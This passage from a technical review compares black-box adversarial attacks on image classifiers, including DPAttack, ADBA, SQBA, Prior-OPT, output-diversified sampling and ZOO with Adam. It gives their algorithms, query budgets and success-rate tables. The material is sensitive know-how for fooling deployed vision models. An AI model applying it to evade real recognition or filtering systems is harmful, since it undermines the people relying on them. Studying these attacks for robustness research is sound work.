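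DPAttack's search modifies ADBA's, which is RayS without the full binary search after each successful flip. Wang and colleagues saw that the attacker only needs to know which of two directions is better, and can often find out without measuring either boundary distance precisely.

An ADBA attacker cuts the list of pixel values into ever smaller equal parts, as in RayS, but works through them in pairs. The attacker flips each part of a pair separately to get two candidate directions, then tests both at the best distance so far. If neither changes the label, the attacker keeps the old direction. If only one does, it becomes the new direction. If both do, the attacker halves the distance and tests them again, moving outwards if both fail and inwards if both succeed, until only one succeeds. That one becomes the new direction, and the attacker records its distance as the new best.

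If the boundary distances of the two candidates are independent and the attacker tests at the median of their distribution, each candidate has an even chance of success, so exactly one succeeds half the time. The attacker therefore needs two rounds of two queries on average, or four queries. In tests on six models, the basic version of ADBA used 4.3 to 4.8 queries per pair. A version that estimates the median from a fitted curve used 3.4 to 3.9, while the binary search in RayS takes about ten.

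The overall saving is smaller than these figures suggest, because RayS also spends only one query on a flip that fails. Wang and colleagues report that on ResNet-50, with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05 and a budget of 10,000 queries, ADBA used a mean of 769 queries, 38 per cent fewer than RayS's 1,244. The success rate was 97.9 per cent for ADBA and 98.8 per cent for RayS.

When only one candidate succeeds in the first test, ADBA adopts it without checking whether its boundary is closer than the old direction's, so the change may not be an improvement. Wang and colleagues found that this check would double the number of queries for little benefit.

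### Why equal parts can cancel gains

ADBA's equal parts suit an all-ones start, which has no pattern to disturb, but they can work badly on a start made of patches. Suppose one part covers two patches of 100 values each, and 70 signs agree with the gradient in the first patch but only 40 in the second. Flipping the second patch alone would correct a net 20 signs. Flipping both also spoils a net 40 signs in the first patch, which leaves the direction 20 signs worse. The attacker will probably reject the flip and miss the gain from the second patch, a problem Liu and colleagues call gain cancellation.

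The search avoids splitting runs of equal signs. The attacker lists the runs of minus signs, then the runs of plus signs, merges them into two groups, then four, then eight, and flips whole groups in pairs as in ADBA. Another change is that when only one candidate succeeds, the attacker compares it with an earlier candidate that also succeeded alone, instead of accepting it at once.

The paper offers two theorems in support of this search. The first states that, after any number of queries, the expected share of correct signs is at least as high as in a search that uses equal parts. Its proof assumes that neighbouring runs cancel each other's gains because their signs are opposite, but whether they cancel depends on whether each run agrees with the gradient. Two neighbouring runs can both be wrong, in which case flipping them together gains more than flipping either one alone.

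According to the second theorem, repeated halving takes about log₂(d/b) steps to isolate a stretch of b values over which the gradient keeps the same sign. The new search takes about one step for each run that overlaps the stretch. Among the largest 2 per cent of gradient values in convolutional networks such as ResNet-50, these stretches are only about one value long, so halving takes about 17 steps and the new search about one. However, flipping a run also changes every other stretch inside it. The gradient of an ImageNet image had more than 50,000 stretches, while the start had 11,000 runs with blocks 8 pixels wide, so the attacker cannot correct every stretch separately.

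Short attacks end before the search reaches single runs anyway. At four or five queries per pair, 500 queries cover 200 to 250 groups, each still containing dozens of runs. Experiments are needed to show whether the search helps within such a budget.

### Results against ADBA

Liu and colleagues attacked ResNet-50 on 200 ImageNet images with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05. The table shows the success rates of RayS, ADBA and both versions of DPAttack.

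| Query budget | RayS | ADBA | DPAttack, fixed block width | DPAttack, width chosen per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16.5% | 22.5% | 51.5% | 55.0% |
| 100 | 25.0% | 49.5% | 62.0% | 66.0% |
| 200 | 51.0% | 71.0% | 75.5% | 75.0% |
| 500 | 70.5% | 87.5% | 90.0% | 92.0% |
| 1,000 | 89.5% | 93.5% | 95.5% | 97.5% |
| 5,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The advantage is largest at the beginning. With a fixed block width, DPAttack had succeeded on 37.0 per cent of the images after 10 queries, while ADBA had not succeeded on any. The search has hardly begun by then, so these successes must come almost entirely from the starting point. This fits the measured median distance to the boundary of 0.069, since with that median a good share of the images should start within the limit of 0.05.

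By 1,000 queries, the lead of the version that chooses the width per image has shrunk to 4 percentage points, or eight of the 200 images. Differences of this size may be partly due to chance. In the same test, HopSkipJump's success rate fell from 20.0 to 16.5 per cent when its budget rose from 300 to 400 queries. A larger budget should not make an attack worse, so the drop probably came from random variation or from tuning HopSkipJump separately for each budget.

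With a limit of 5,000 queries, both attacks succeeded on every image, so the averages include all of them. ADBA needed a mean of 249 queries and a median of 102, while DPAttack with a width chosen per image needed a mean of 180 and a median of 39. The median fell by 62 per cent and the mean by 28 per cent, so the percentage savings are greatest on images that were already easy to attack.

ADBA did much better here than in its own paper, where it needed a mean of 769 queries on ResNet-50 and failed on about 2 per cent of 1,000 images. The two papers may have used differently trained versions of the model, so their query counts cannot be compared directly.

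DPAttack had a similar early lead on eight other undefended ImageNet models. Across all nine, including ResNet-50, choosing the width per image raised the success rate at 50 queries by 8 to 44.5 points over ADBA. At 500 queries the result depended on the type of model. With a fixed width, DPAttack beat ADBA by 0.5 to 4 points on six convolutional networks and by 5.5 to 15.5 points on three transformers. With the width chosen per image, it did worse than ADBA on two of the convolutional networks, by 4.5 points on ConvNeXt and 0.5 on EfficientNet.

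### Separating the start from the search

DPAttack changes both the start and the search, so its lead over ADBA does not show which change helped. Liu and colleagues separated them by running each start with each search, on the vision transformer and on a WideResNet-50 that had undergone adversarial training. These are the success rates after 500 queries:

| Start | Transformer, ADBA's search | Transformer, new search | WideResNet, ADBA's search | WideResNet, new search |
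|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 52.5% | 70.5% | 16.5% | 42.0% |
| Uniform noise | 62.5% | 72.0% | 18.0% | 43.5% |
| Random photograph | 76.5% | 76.0% | 36.5% | 43.0% |
| All-ones | 75.5% | 75.5% | 45.0% | 45.0% |
| Alternating segments | 63.5% | 82.5% | 27.5% | 44.0% |
| Coloured squares | 75.5% | 81.5% | 35.0% | 48.0% |
| Image frequencies | 75.5% | 85.5% | 28.5% | 47.0% |
| Frequencies or squares, whichever is closer | 77.0% | 85.5% | 37.0% | 50.5% |

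At 500 queries, the frequency start beat all-ones on both models only with the new search. On the transformer, both starts reached 75.5 per cent with ADBA's search. The new search raised the frequency start to 85.5 per cent and left all-ones unchanged. On the WideResNet, the frequency start reached only 28.5 per cent with ADBA's search, against 45.0 for all-ones, but it was 2 points ahead with the new search.

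A starting point can evidently be close to the boundary and still be a poor place to search from. The choice of starting photograph mattered in a similar way in tests by Vo and colleagues.

Both searches gave the same result in the all-ones rows, where the start is one long run with no pattern to follow. The new search's extra comparison with earlier candidates therefore seems to add little by itself, and the improvement must come mainly from how the attacker groups the signs.

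Preserving patches cannot be the whole explanation. Gaussian noise has no patches worth keeping, yet the new search raised its success rate by 18 points on the transformer and by 25.5 on the WideResNet. The order in which the attacker lists the runs may be part of the reason. Plus and minus runs alternate, so their numbers are about equal, and the first group contains practically all the minus signs. Flipping that group turns any start into all-ones, so an attacker who begins badly can switch to all-ones straight away if it works at the current distance. This would fit the WideResNet results, where every start ended within 6 points of all-ones under the new search.

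At smaller budgets, the start does help by itself. The next table shows success rates on the transformer when the attacker uses whichever of the frequency and coloured-square starts is closer, first with ADBA's search and then with the new search.

| Query budget | ADBA | New start, ADBA's search | New start, new search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 17.0% | 29.5% | 30.0% |
| 100 | 35.5% | 44.5% | 44.5% |
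| 200 | 52.5% | 58.0% | 64.5% |
| 300 | 63.5% | 63.5% | 74.5% |
| 500 | 75.5% | 77.0% | 85.5% |
| 1,000 | 85.5% | 84.5% | 89.5% |
| 3,000 | 97.5% | 94.5% | 98.0% |

Up to 100 queries, the whole gain comes from the start. By 300, the start gives no advantage with ADBA's search, and by 3,000 it is slightly harmful. The new search contributes most at 300 to 500 queries, where it adds 8.5 to 11 points. The new search mattered less on CIFAR-10, where going back to equal parts changed the success rate against VGG-16, a convolutional network, by between −4.5 and +2.5 points, depending on the budget.

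The method also works under ℓ2 limits but helps little with targeted attacks. On ResNet-50 with an ℓ2 limit of 5, the better version of DPAttack succeeded on 18.0 per cent of images after 100 queries, twice the rate of the best rival, and on 67.5 per cent after 5,000, compared with the best rival's 61.5 per cent. In a targeted attack, the attacker needs to know where to place the features of the target class, and the frequency variances contain no information about position. Liu and colleagues suggest taking that information from the Fourier phase of a target-class image, which records where its patterns lie, but they leave this to future work.

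## Starting points found with gradients

DPAttack starts from random noise, which is as likely to point against the model's gradient as along it. An attacker who has a surrogate model can usually find a better starting point by running PGD on the surrogate and beginning the attack on the target from the result. This works because the surrogate's gradients are exact and require no queries to the target, and a change that fools one image classifier often brings another closer to a mistake.

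In a hard-label ray search, this takes three steps:

1. Run PGD on the surrogate, starting from the clean image x₀, to get an altered image x̃.
2. Keep only the direction of the change, θ₀ = (x̃ − x₀) / ‖x̃ − x₀‖.
3. Use a binary search on the target to find g(θ₀), the distance at which its label changes in that direction.

Only the third step uses queries, about 10 to 20 depending on the precision. PGD normally takes sign steps, but Adam would also work here because the gradients are exact.

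An ordinary transfer attack fails if the target still labels x̃ correctly. In a ray search, the attacker can move farther along θ₀ until the label changes and then use queries to shrink the perturbation. A surrogate that gets the direction only roughly right can therefore save queries.

### Early surrogate starts

*Local Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Xiang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) added a start of this kind to two score-based attacks. The start took up to five sign steps on VGG-16 and changed only the pixels that a saliency map marked as important. The image was sent to the target after each step, so the start used at most five queries. If the target still classified the image correctly after the fifth step, the score-based attack continued from that image.

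Xiang and colleagues tested on 410 pictures from Google. Against ResNet-50, the starting point cut the mean number of queries from 405 to 223 for a random search, and from 19,124 to 8,377 for an attack that estimates gradients. Against Inception-v3, the means fell from 716 to 280 and from 18,186 to 12,627. However, the size of the perturbation was not held fixed, and the gradient-estimating attack on Inception-v3 changed the image much more when it used the starting point. Its peak signal-to-noise ratio, which measures how closely the altered image matches the original, fell from 42.7 to 34.3 decibels, roughly a sevenfold increase in the mean squared change.

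*Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack* (Park, Miller and McLaughlin, 2024) applies the idea to hard-label attacks with very small query budgets. Its untargeted attack, SQBA, takes the sign of the surrogate's gradient at the clean image, equivalent to a single PGD step, and moves to the decision boundary by binary search.

The attacker also uses the surrogate in the search that follows. The surrogate's gradient at the clean image points along the perturbation, so it is of little use for moving sideways along the boundary. About a fifth of the way towards the adversarial example, the gradient is almost perpendicular to the perturbation. The attacker computes gradients at several points beyond that and uses queries to find which gradient brings the image closest to the original. When the steps become very small, the attacker switches to HopSkipJump's gradient estimate, but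 with about a tenth as many probes as HopSkipJump uses.

The table compares the success rates of SQBA, using the better of two surrogates, with those of the best of four other attacks: HopSkipJump, Sign-OPT, the Boundary Attack and its biased variant. An attack succeeded if the ℓ2 norm of the perturbation was at most 10 per cent of the ℓ2 norm of the clean image.

| Target | 100 queries, best rival | 100 queries, SQBA | 250 queries, best rival | 250 queries, SQBA | 1,000 queries, best rival | 1,000 queries, SQBA |
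|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 8.5% | 38.4% | 10.5% | 52.1% | 60.5% | 82.0% |
| MobileNet-V2, CIFAR-10 | 26.8% | 72.0% | 32.0% | 83.6% | 85.6% | 97.6% |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 11.4% | 65.5% | 13.6% | 69.2% | 40.8% | 80.9% |
| EfficientNet-b3, ImageNet | 5.5% | 33.8% | 7.5% | 38.2% | 24.6% | 55.2% |

At 100 and 250 queries, SQBA succeeded about five times as often as the best rival on three of the four models. These results largely reflect the methods' starting points, because neither HopSkipJump nor Sign-OPT has made much progress after 100 queries. At 1,000 queries, SQBA's success rate was 1.1 to 2.2 times that of the best rival.

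The size limit is also fairly loose, which favours an attack that begins close to the boundary. If the pixel values of an ImageNet picture have a root mean square of 0.5, the limit allows an ℓ2 perturbation of about 19. Park and colleagues did not run their search from an ordinary starting point, so their tests do not show how much of the gain came from the surrogate's first gradient.

### Using the surrogate at every update

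Tests of Prior-OPT, the hard-label attack by Ma and colleagues, separate the effect of the starting point from that of the search. Untargeted attacks can begin either with PGD on a surrogate model or with the best of 100 random directions. In both cases, the surrogate then contributes to every gradient estimate, as it does in PARS-OPT, the attack by Xu and colleagues. Targeted attacks start from a photograph of the target class, probably because targeted adversarial examples transfer poorly.

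For the estimate, the attacker wants to know how the surrogate's own boundary distance changes with the direction θ. A binary search gives the distance but no gradient. Ma and colleagues get round this with a margin h(θ, λ), which is the surrogate's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class, at distance λ along θ. The margin is zero on the surrogate's boundary. The attacker sets λ to the surrogate's boundary distance, holds it there, and computes the gradient of h with respect to θ. Because the margin stays at zero all along the boundary,

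∇g = −∇_θ h / (∂h/∂λ)

The margin falls as λ passes the boundary, so the fraction's denominator is negative and the two gradients point the same way. The attacker can therefore use the gradient of h in place of the gradient of g.

The surrogate may differ from the target, so the attacker must decide how much weight to give the surrogate's gradient. In Prior-Sign-OPT, a simpler version, the attacker tests this gradient with one query, as in Sign-OPT, and adds it to the random directions with a plus or minus sign, so it has no more influence than any single random direction. In Prior-OPT, the attacker first combines the random directions into one vector using sign tests. The attacker then uses binary searches on the target to measure the slope of g along that vector and along the surrogate's gradient, and weights each direction by its slope.

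Let α be the cosine of the angle between the surrogate's gradient and the true one. If one of the q directions comes from the surrogate, the cosine γ between Prior-OPT's estimate and the true gradient satisfies

average of γ² = α² + (1 − α²) × [(2/π)(q − 2) + 1] / (d − 1)

If α is 0.1 and q is 200 on ImageNet, Sign-OPT alone reaches a typical cosine of 0.029, Prior-Sign-OPT 0.036 and Prior-OPT 0.104. Even a perfect surrogate would give Prior-Sign-OPT a cosine of only 0.07, because 199 random directions would each get the same weight as the correct one.

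Ma and colleagues calculate that Prior-OPT gives a better estimate than Sign-OPT whenever α² exceeds about 2/(πd), which on ImageNet means an α above 0.002. This calculation leaves out the queries used by the binary searches. If the two searches take 20 queries each, a Sign-OPT attacker could use the same 40 queries for more sign tests, and α would have to exceed about 0.013. This threshold is still low for ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, sign tests alone give a cosine of 0.20, so a surrogate improves the estimate less. SQBA and Prior-Sign-OPT gave the best results on that dataset.

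The attacker still needs random directions as well as the surrogate's gradients. In a targeted attack on GC ViT, a vision transformer, a version of Prior-Sign-OPT that used only ResNet-50's gradients had a mean ℓ2 perturbation of 51.0 after both 5,000 and 20,000 queries. Sign-OPT, which has no surrogate, reached 13.2. The surrogate's gradients also take computing time. On one graphics processor, attacking a single image on ResNet-101 with 10,000 queries took 342 seconds with Prior-OPT and 112 seconds with Sign-OPT.

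### With and without the PGD start

The next table shows Prior-OPT's mean ℓ2 perturbation over 1,000 ImageNet images. Each cell lists the figure for the random start first, then the figure for the PGD start. ConViT, one of the surrogates, is a vision transformer.

| Target (surrogate) | 1,000 queries | 2,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 (ResNet-50) | 18.4; 4.9 | 7.1; 3.8 | 2.8; 2.7 | 2.2; 2.1 |
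| SENet-154 (ResNet-50) | 29.6; 12.0 | 14.2; 8.4 | 5.5; 4.9 | 3.4; 3.2 |
| Inception-v4 (Inception-ResNet-v2) | 49.3; 22.9 | 18.1; 12.2 | 5.7; 6.6 | 4.0; 4.5 |
| ViT (ConViT) | 26.6; 8.7 | 11.7; 6.6 | 5.2; 4.6 | 3.8; 3.5 |
| GC ViT (ConViT) | 39.5; 16.9 | 19.0; 10.7 | 7.6; 6.0 | 4.5; 4.0 |

At 1,000 queries, the PGD start cut the mean perturbation by 54 to 73 per cent. It also raised the success rate by 47 to 57 percentage points, with an ℓ2 limit of 16.4 for Inception-v4 and 12.3 for the other models. Part of this early gain comes from skipping the 100 random directions, each of which takes at least one query to test.

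By 10,000 queries, most of the advantage had disappeared. The mean perturbation was still slightly smaller on four of the five models, but the success rate was within 1 point of the random start's on all five, and slightly lower on four.

On Inception-v4, the search with the PGD start fell behind the search without it between 3,000 and 4,000 queries and stayed behind. The same happened on Inception-v3, where the final mean was 4.5 with the PGD start and 4.1 without it. PGD may have led the search into a local minimum, as some starting photographs seem to have done in the tests by Vo and colleagues.

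The PGD start also changes which search works best. From a random start, Prior-OPT ended with a smaller mean perturbation than Prior-Sign-OPT on all five models. From the PGD start, Prior-Sign-OPT had the smaller mean on four of the five, including ResNet-101 (2.05 against 2.11) and ViT (3.17 against 3.51). PGD has already followed the surrogate's gradients for many steps, so the same surrogate may have little left to add, which would make the queries that Prior-OPT uses to weight those gradients no longer worthwhile.

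### The same start in other attacks

Ma and colleagues also gave the PGD start to SQBA and the Biased Boundary Attack of Brunner and colleagues. In these tests, both attacks already used a surrogate during the search. The table shows success rates without and then with the PGD start on three of the five models.

| Target and query budget | SQBA | Biased Boundary Attack | Prior-OPT |
|---|---|---|---|
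| ResNet-101, 1,000 | 78.7%; 88.5% | 47.6%; 89.8% | 42.0%; 94.6% |
| ViT, 1,000 | 55.9%; 67.1% | 19.0%; 69.9% | 26.2%; 83.6% |
| GC ViT, 1,000 | 38.1%; 50.2% | 10.7%; 51.7% | 10.0%; 63.2% |
| ResNet-101, 10,000 | 98.9%; 99.3% | 86.9%; 97.1% | 100.0%; 99.5% |
| ViT, 10,000 | 98.3%; 98.3% | 79.3%; 91.3% | 99.2%; 98.9% |
| GC ViT, 10,000 | 94.4%; 96.2% | 77.6%; 86.5% | 95.7%; 96.7% |

The benefit carries over to SQBA and the Biased Boundary Attack. SQBA gains less, 10 to 12 points at 1,000 queries, because it already starts from a surrogate gradient. Its gain therefore reflects what a full PGD run adds over a single gradient step. The Biased Boundary Attack gains 41 to 51 points at 1,000 queries and is still 9 to 12 points ahead at 10,000, so a weak search seems to depend on its starting point for more queries.

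When attacks use different starting points, which one performs better can depend on the query budget. At 1,000 queries, the Biased Boundary Attack with a PGD start had a smaller mean perturbation than Prior-OPT with a random start on all five models, but at 5,000 queries Prior-OPT's was smaller on all five.

### Starts that spread out the model's outputs

PGD on one surrogate gives one direction, or several similar ones if the attacker runs it again, so an attacker who wants several different starting points needs another method. Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020) proposed output-diversified sampling in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*. It chooses a random direction in the space of the model's output scores instead of in the space of the image's pixels.

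Let z(x) be the model's raw scores, one for each class, and let w contain one random number between −1 and 1 for each class. The sampled direction is

v(x, w) = ∇ₓ(w · z(x)) / ‖∇ₓ(w · z(x))‖

This is the direction in pixel space that most rapidly raises some scores and lowers others in the proportions given by w. To create a starting point for a white-box attack, the attacker repeats

x_{k+1} = P(x_k + η sign v(x_k, w))

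where η is the step size and P pulls the image back inside the size limit. Two steps are enough. PGD then starts from the resulting image, and each restart uses a new w.

Uniform pixel noise is a poor way to produce different starting points because it is almost perpendicular to the gradient of every score. For the same ℓ2 length, a small step along a score's gradient changes that score about √d times as much as a typical random step (55 times on CIFAR-10). Noise therefore gives images with different pixels but nearly the same scores, and PGD is likely to move them all to similar points.

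Tashiro and colleagues checked this on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model by measuring the mean distance between the scores of different starts. The distance was 0.38 with uniform noise and 6.41 with their method. Two ordinary PGD steps from random noise gave only 0.43, so the spread comes from the random choice of w, not just from following a gradient.

They then compared PGD started from uniform noise with PGD started from their own points, using 20 restarts and the same total number of steps. With their starting points, the accuracy of adversarially trained models, where lower means a stronger attack, fell from 46.06 to 44.45 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 43.5 to 42.3 per cent on ImageNet, but only from 90.31 to 90.21 per cent on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They suggest that the MNIST model is closer to linear, so noise in the pixels already spreads its scores reasonably well.

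The saving in computation was much larger than the gain in strength. On CIFAR-10, a tuned version reduced accuracy to 44.00 per cent with 3,000 gradient steps per image. MultiTargeted, an earlier attack that aims at a different wrong class on each restart, reduced it to 44.03 per cent with 180,000 steps.

### From starting points to search directions

In their black-box tests, Tashiro and colleagues used output-diversified sampling to choose search directions. The attack starts from its usual point, but directions computed on surrogate models replace the random ones in the search. They attacked a ResNet-50 with 300 ImageNet images. SimBA and RGF are both score-based attacks. SimBA adds or subtracts one direction at a time, and RGF estimates the gradient from finite differences.

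| Attack and measure | Untargeted, ordinary | Untargeted, diversified | Targeted, ordinary | Targeted, diversified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA, mean queries | 909 | 242 | 7,114 | 3,503 |
| RGF under an ℓ2 limit, mean queries | 633 | 133 | 3,141 | 1,043 |
| Boundary Attack, median ℓ2 after 10,000 queries | 4.30 | 0.57 | 27.05 | 3.76 |

SimBA and the Boundary Attack used four surrogates, and RGF used one. The success rates of the two score-based attacks hardly changed, so a higher failure rate does not explain the lower query counts. With diversified directions, the Boundary Attack also did much better than HopSkipJump, which had medians of 1.79 (untargeted) and 18.25 (targeted).

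The method works partly because it shrinks the space to search. Every sampled direction is a combination of the gradients of the surrogate's class scores, so at any one image, a surrogate with 1,000 classes can produce directions in at most 1,000 dimensions, while the image itself has 150,528. If the target is sensitive to similar directions, the attack wastes few queries.

Spreading directions over many classes also saved more queries than using the gradient of a single loss. P-RGF, a version of RGF that adds the surrogate's loss gradient to the estimate, needed 211 queries in the untargeted test and 2,296 in the targeted one, more than diversified RGF in both cases. But under an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05, the untargeted Square Attack, which uses no surrogate, needed a mean of 60 queries, while diversified RGF needed 78 with four surrogates.

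### When the surrogate is a poor match

A surrogate helps only as far as its gradients resemble the target's. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) lists architecture, capacity and smoothness among the model properties that affect how well attacks transfer. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026) notes that many attacks that add outside information to the search still depend on surrogates that transfer well, or on extra training.

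In 2025, Ma and colleagues measured the effect of the surrogate's architecture by attacking the same vision transformer, ViT, with two surrogates. With ConViT, another transformer, the PGD start reduced Prior-OPT's mean perturbation at 1,000 queries by 67 per cent, from 26.6 to 8.7. With ResNet-50, a convolutional network, it reduced the mean by 32 per cent, from 42.8 to 29.1.

With the ResNet-50 surrogate, Prior-OPT eventually did worse than Sign-OPT, which uses no surrogate. After 10,000 queries, Prior-OPT's mean perturbation was 5.0 with the PGD start and 5.2 without it, compared with 4.6 for Sign-OPT. A likely cause is that Prior-OPT kept using queries at every update to measure the gradient of a poor surrogate. The PGD start was probably not the cause, since Prior-Sign-OPT ended at 4.3 from the same start. On two other transformers, GC ViT and Swin, Prior-OPT with ResNet-50 and the PGD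 start ended with a smaller mean perturbation than Sign-OPT.

Using ResNet-50 as the only surrogate did more harm under an ℓ∞ limit. After 10,000 queries on SENet-154 and all three transformers, Prior-OPT without the PGD start had a mean ℓ∞ perturbation 40 to 90 per cent larger than Sign-OPT's. Among these four models, Prior-OPT beat Sign-OPT only on Swin, with ConViT as a second surrogate, while at least one version of Prior-Sign-OPT beat it on every model except ViT. The paper nevertheless describes both attacks as surpassing Sign-OPT under this norm.

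An attacker who does not know the target's architecture can use several surrogates. Against Swin, Prior-OPT's mean ℓ2 perturbation after 10,000 queries was 9.6 with ResNet-50 alone, 4.9 after adding ConViT and 2.6 with five surrogates. Each extra surrogate requires another binary search per update, so the benefit takes more queries to appear. At 1,000 queries, five surrogates did slightly worse than three. The PGD start uses only the first surrogate, however many there are. *RobustBlack* (2024) describes a different approach, BASES, as an ensemble attack that adjusts each surrogate's weight according to the target's answers.

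Differences in training data between the surrogates and the target seem to reduce the attack's success less than one might expect. Ma and colleagues attacked CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and text from the internet, with surrogates trained on ImageNet. After 10,000 queries, Sign-OPT had succeeded on 19.4 per cent of the images, Prior-OPT with ResNet-50 on 51.4 per cent and Prior-OPT with five surrogates on 89.8 per cent. These tests did not use the PGD start, and they included only images that CLIP and all five surrogates classified correctly, which may have made the models look more alike than they are.

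Tashiro and colleagues also trained surrogates on 100 ImageNet classes, none of which appeared in the attack. Such a surrogate has no score for the correct label, so an attacker cannot run ordinary PGD to lower that score. Output-diversified sampling still works because it needs no correct label. With these surrogates, the Boundary Attack's median untargeted perturbation after 10,000 queries was 0.98, compared with 0.57 with the original, fully trained surrogates and 4.30 with none. The targeted medians, in the same order, were 8.39, 3.76 and 27.05. Some of the gap between the two sets of surrogates may come from architecture, because the new set was five copies of ResNet-18 while the original set was four different networks. Surrogates with random weights produced no spread in the target's scores, so the method needs a trained model.

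Adversarial training of the target caused the largest loss in these tests. Park and colleagues ran SQBA with ordinary surrogates against two CIFAR-10 models, before and after adversarial training. On ResNet-18, SQBA's lead over HopSkipJump at 1,000 queries shrank from 18.7 percentage points to 0.4, with SQBA succeeding 22.5 per cent of the time on the defended model and HopSkipJump 22.1 per cent. On MobileNet-V2, the lead fell from 10 points to 4.3. They reported only budgets of 750 and 1,000 queries for the defended models, so it is unclear whether any of SQBA's large advantage at 100 queries survives. They acknowledge that SQBA does worse when the surrogate's gradients disagree with the target's.

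Ma and colleagues attacked defended models using surrogates that were also adversarially trained, and got the best results on ImageNet by combining two surrogates. To choose such surrogates in advance, an attacker would have to know or guess how the defender trained the target.

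## Adam on estimated gradients

An attacker without a suitable surrogate has to estimate gradients from the target's outputs. The attacker can still save queries by using each estimate better, for instance by replacing the plain gradient step with Adam. *ZOO* (2017) describes an early score-based attack that does this, starting from the clean image and applying Adam to one pixel value at a time.

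### One pixel value at a time

The ZOO attacker looks for an image x that minimises

‖x − x₀‖² + c · f(x)

The first term is the squared ℓ2 length of the perturbation. The second, f(x), measures how far the attack is from success, and c sets the balance between the two. In an untargeted attack, f(x) is the logarithm of the model's confidence in the correct class minus the logarithm of its highest confidence in any other class, or zero if that difference is negative. Once the label changes, f(x) is zero and only the perturbation remains to be reduced. The logarithms help because a well-trained model often puts nearly all its confidence in one class.

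Writing L for the whole expression, the attacker estimates its gradient by moving a single pixel value up and down by a tiny amount h:

ĝᵢ = [L(x + h eᵢ) − L(x − h eᵢ)] / 2h

Here eᵢ is the direction that changes only pixel value i. The result is almost exact for that value, whereas an estimate from one random direction is almost entirely noise. But this method takes two queries per value, or 536,406 for one full gradient on Inception-v3. The attacker therefore picks 128 values at random, measures and updates only those, then picks another 128. Each round takes 256 queries.

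The ZOO researchers tried several rules for turning these measurements into moves and found that Adam clearly outperformed plain gradient steps.

### Adam's update

Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, designed the rule for training models on noisy gradients. It treats each coordinate separately, which in an attack means each pixel value. If g_t is the gradient in one coordinate at step t, the update is

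m_t = β₁ m_{t−1} + (1 − β₁) g_t

v_t = β₂ v_{t−1} + (1 − β₂) g_t²

x_t = x_{t−1} − α m̂_t / (√v̂_t + ε)

The symbols have these meanings:

- m_t is a running average of the gradients, which supplies the momentum.
- v_t is a running average of their squares.
- β₁ and β₂ are decay rates between 0 and 1, which set how much of each old average survives a step. The defaults are 0.9 and 0.999, so the averages reach back roughly 10 and 1,000 steps.
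- m̂_t = m_t / (1 − β₁ᵗ) and v̂_t = v_t / (1 − β₂ᵗ) are the same averages after bias correction. Both averages start at zero and would otherwise be too small in the first steps.
- α is the step size, 0.001 by default, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

Multiplying every gradient by the same constant leaves the step unchanged, because the constant cancels in the division. Steady gradients give steps of about α. If the gradient keeps changing sign, m_t shrinks while v_t does not, so the steps get shorter.

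A small example shows how Adam's steps differ from plain and sign steps. Suppose an attacker's three successive gradient estimates are 4, −3, 4 in the first coordinate and 1, 1, 1 in the second. Both decay rates are 0.5, both averages start at zero, the step size is 1, and there is no bias correction. In the first coordinate, m_t is 2, −0.5 and then 1.75, while v_t is 8, 8.5 and then 12.25. The third step is therefore 1.75 / √12.25 = 0.5. The table lists all the steps, leaving out the minus sign in the update.

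| Rule | Estimates 4, −3, 4 | Total | Estimates 1, 1, 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step | 4, −3, 4 | 5 | 1, 1, 1 | 3 |
| Sign step | 1, −1, 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 3 |
| Adam | 0.707, −0.171, 0.500 | 1.04 | 0.707, 0.866, 0.935 | 2.51 |

Plain steps move farther in the first coordinate because its estimates are larger, even though they differ in sign. Sign steps and Adam move farther in the second, where the estimates have the same sign. These two rules differ at the second step in the first coordinate, where the sign step undoes the first and Adam barely moves. With bias correction, Adam's totals would be 1.34 and 3.

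### How well ZOO worked

On CIFAR-10, *ZOO* reports that targeted attacks with Adam succeeded 96.8 per cent of the time, with a mean ℓ2 perturbation of 0.399. The white-box attack on which the researchers modelled theirs succeeded every time, with a mean of 0.380. Newton's method, which divides the gradient by an estimate of the curvature, succeeded 97.0 per cent of the time but needed a larger perturbation, 0.542. In *ZOO Attack*, the page that accompanies their code, the researchers say that Adam usually works better when tuned, while Newton's method is more stable near the best solution. They give no figures for plain gradient steps, so the size of Adam's advantage over such steps is unknown.

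On ImageNet, ZOO fooled Inception-v3 on 88.9 per cent of 150 images, with a mean ℓ2 perturbation of 1.20. The white-box attack fooled it on all 150, with a mean of 0.37. ZOO could use up to 1,500 rounds, or 384,000 queries, per image, even though it searched only for a perturbation of 32 × 32 pixels and then enlarged it to the full image size.

The researchers also ran a harder, targeted attack to make the model label one picture of a bagel as a grand piano. They began with a 32 × 32 perturbation, switched to 64 × 64 after 2,000 rounds and to 128 × 128 after 10,000, and concentrated on the regions that had changed most. The attack first succeeded after 15,227 rounds, or 3.9 million queries. Without the focus on those regions, it took 2,176 more rounds. When the researchers searched the largest perturbation from the beginning, the attack had not succeeded after 20,000 rounds.

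After the label had changed, the attack kept pushing towards the target class when it should have been shrinking the perturbation. The researchers attributed this to outdated values in Adam's averages, so they also reset those averages to zero at the first success. Their explanation is plausible because a 128 × 128 perturbation has 49,152 values, and each is updated only about once in 384 rounds. An average over ten updates therefore reaches back nearly 4,000 rounds. However, the reset lowered the final ℓ2 perturbation by only 1.6 per cent, from 3.479 to 3.425, and they tested it on this one image.

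*AutoZOOM* (Tu, Ting and colleagues, 2018) soon reduced ZOO's mean query count by at least 93 per cent on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

### Random directions instead of single pixels

*ZO-AdaMM* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2019) combines an Adam-type update with gradient estimates from random directions. In the experiments, each iteration averaged the estimates from ten directions.

The update follows AMSGrad, a variant of Adam. The running averages m_t and v_t are the same as before, but the attacker then computes

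v̂_t = max(v̂_{t−1}, v_t)

x_{t+1} = Π(x_t − α_t m_t / √v̂_t)

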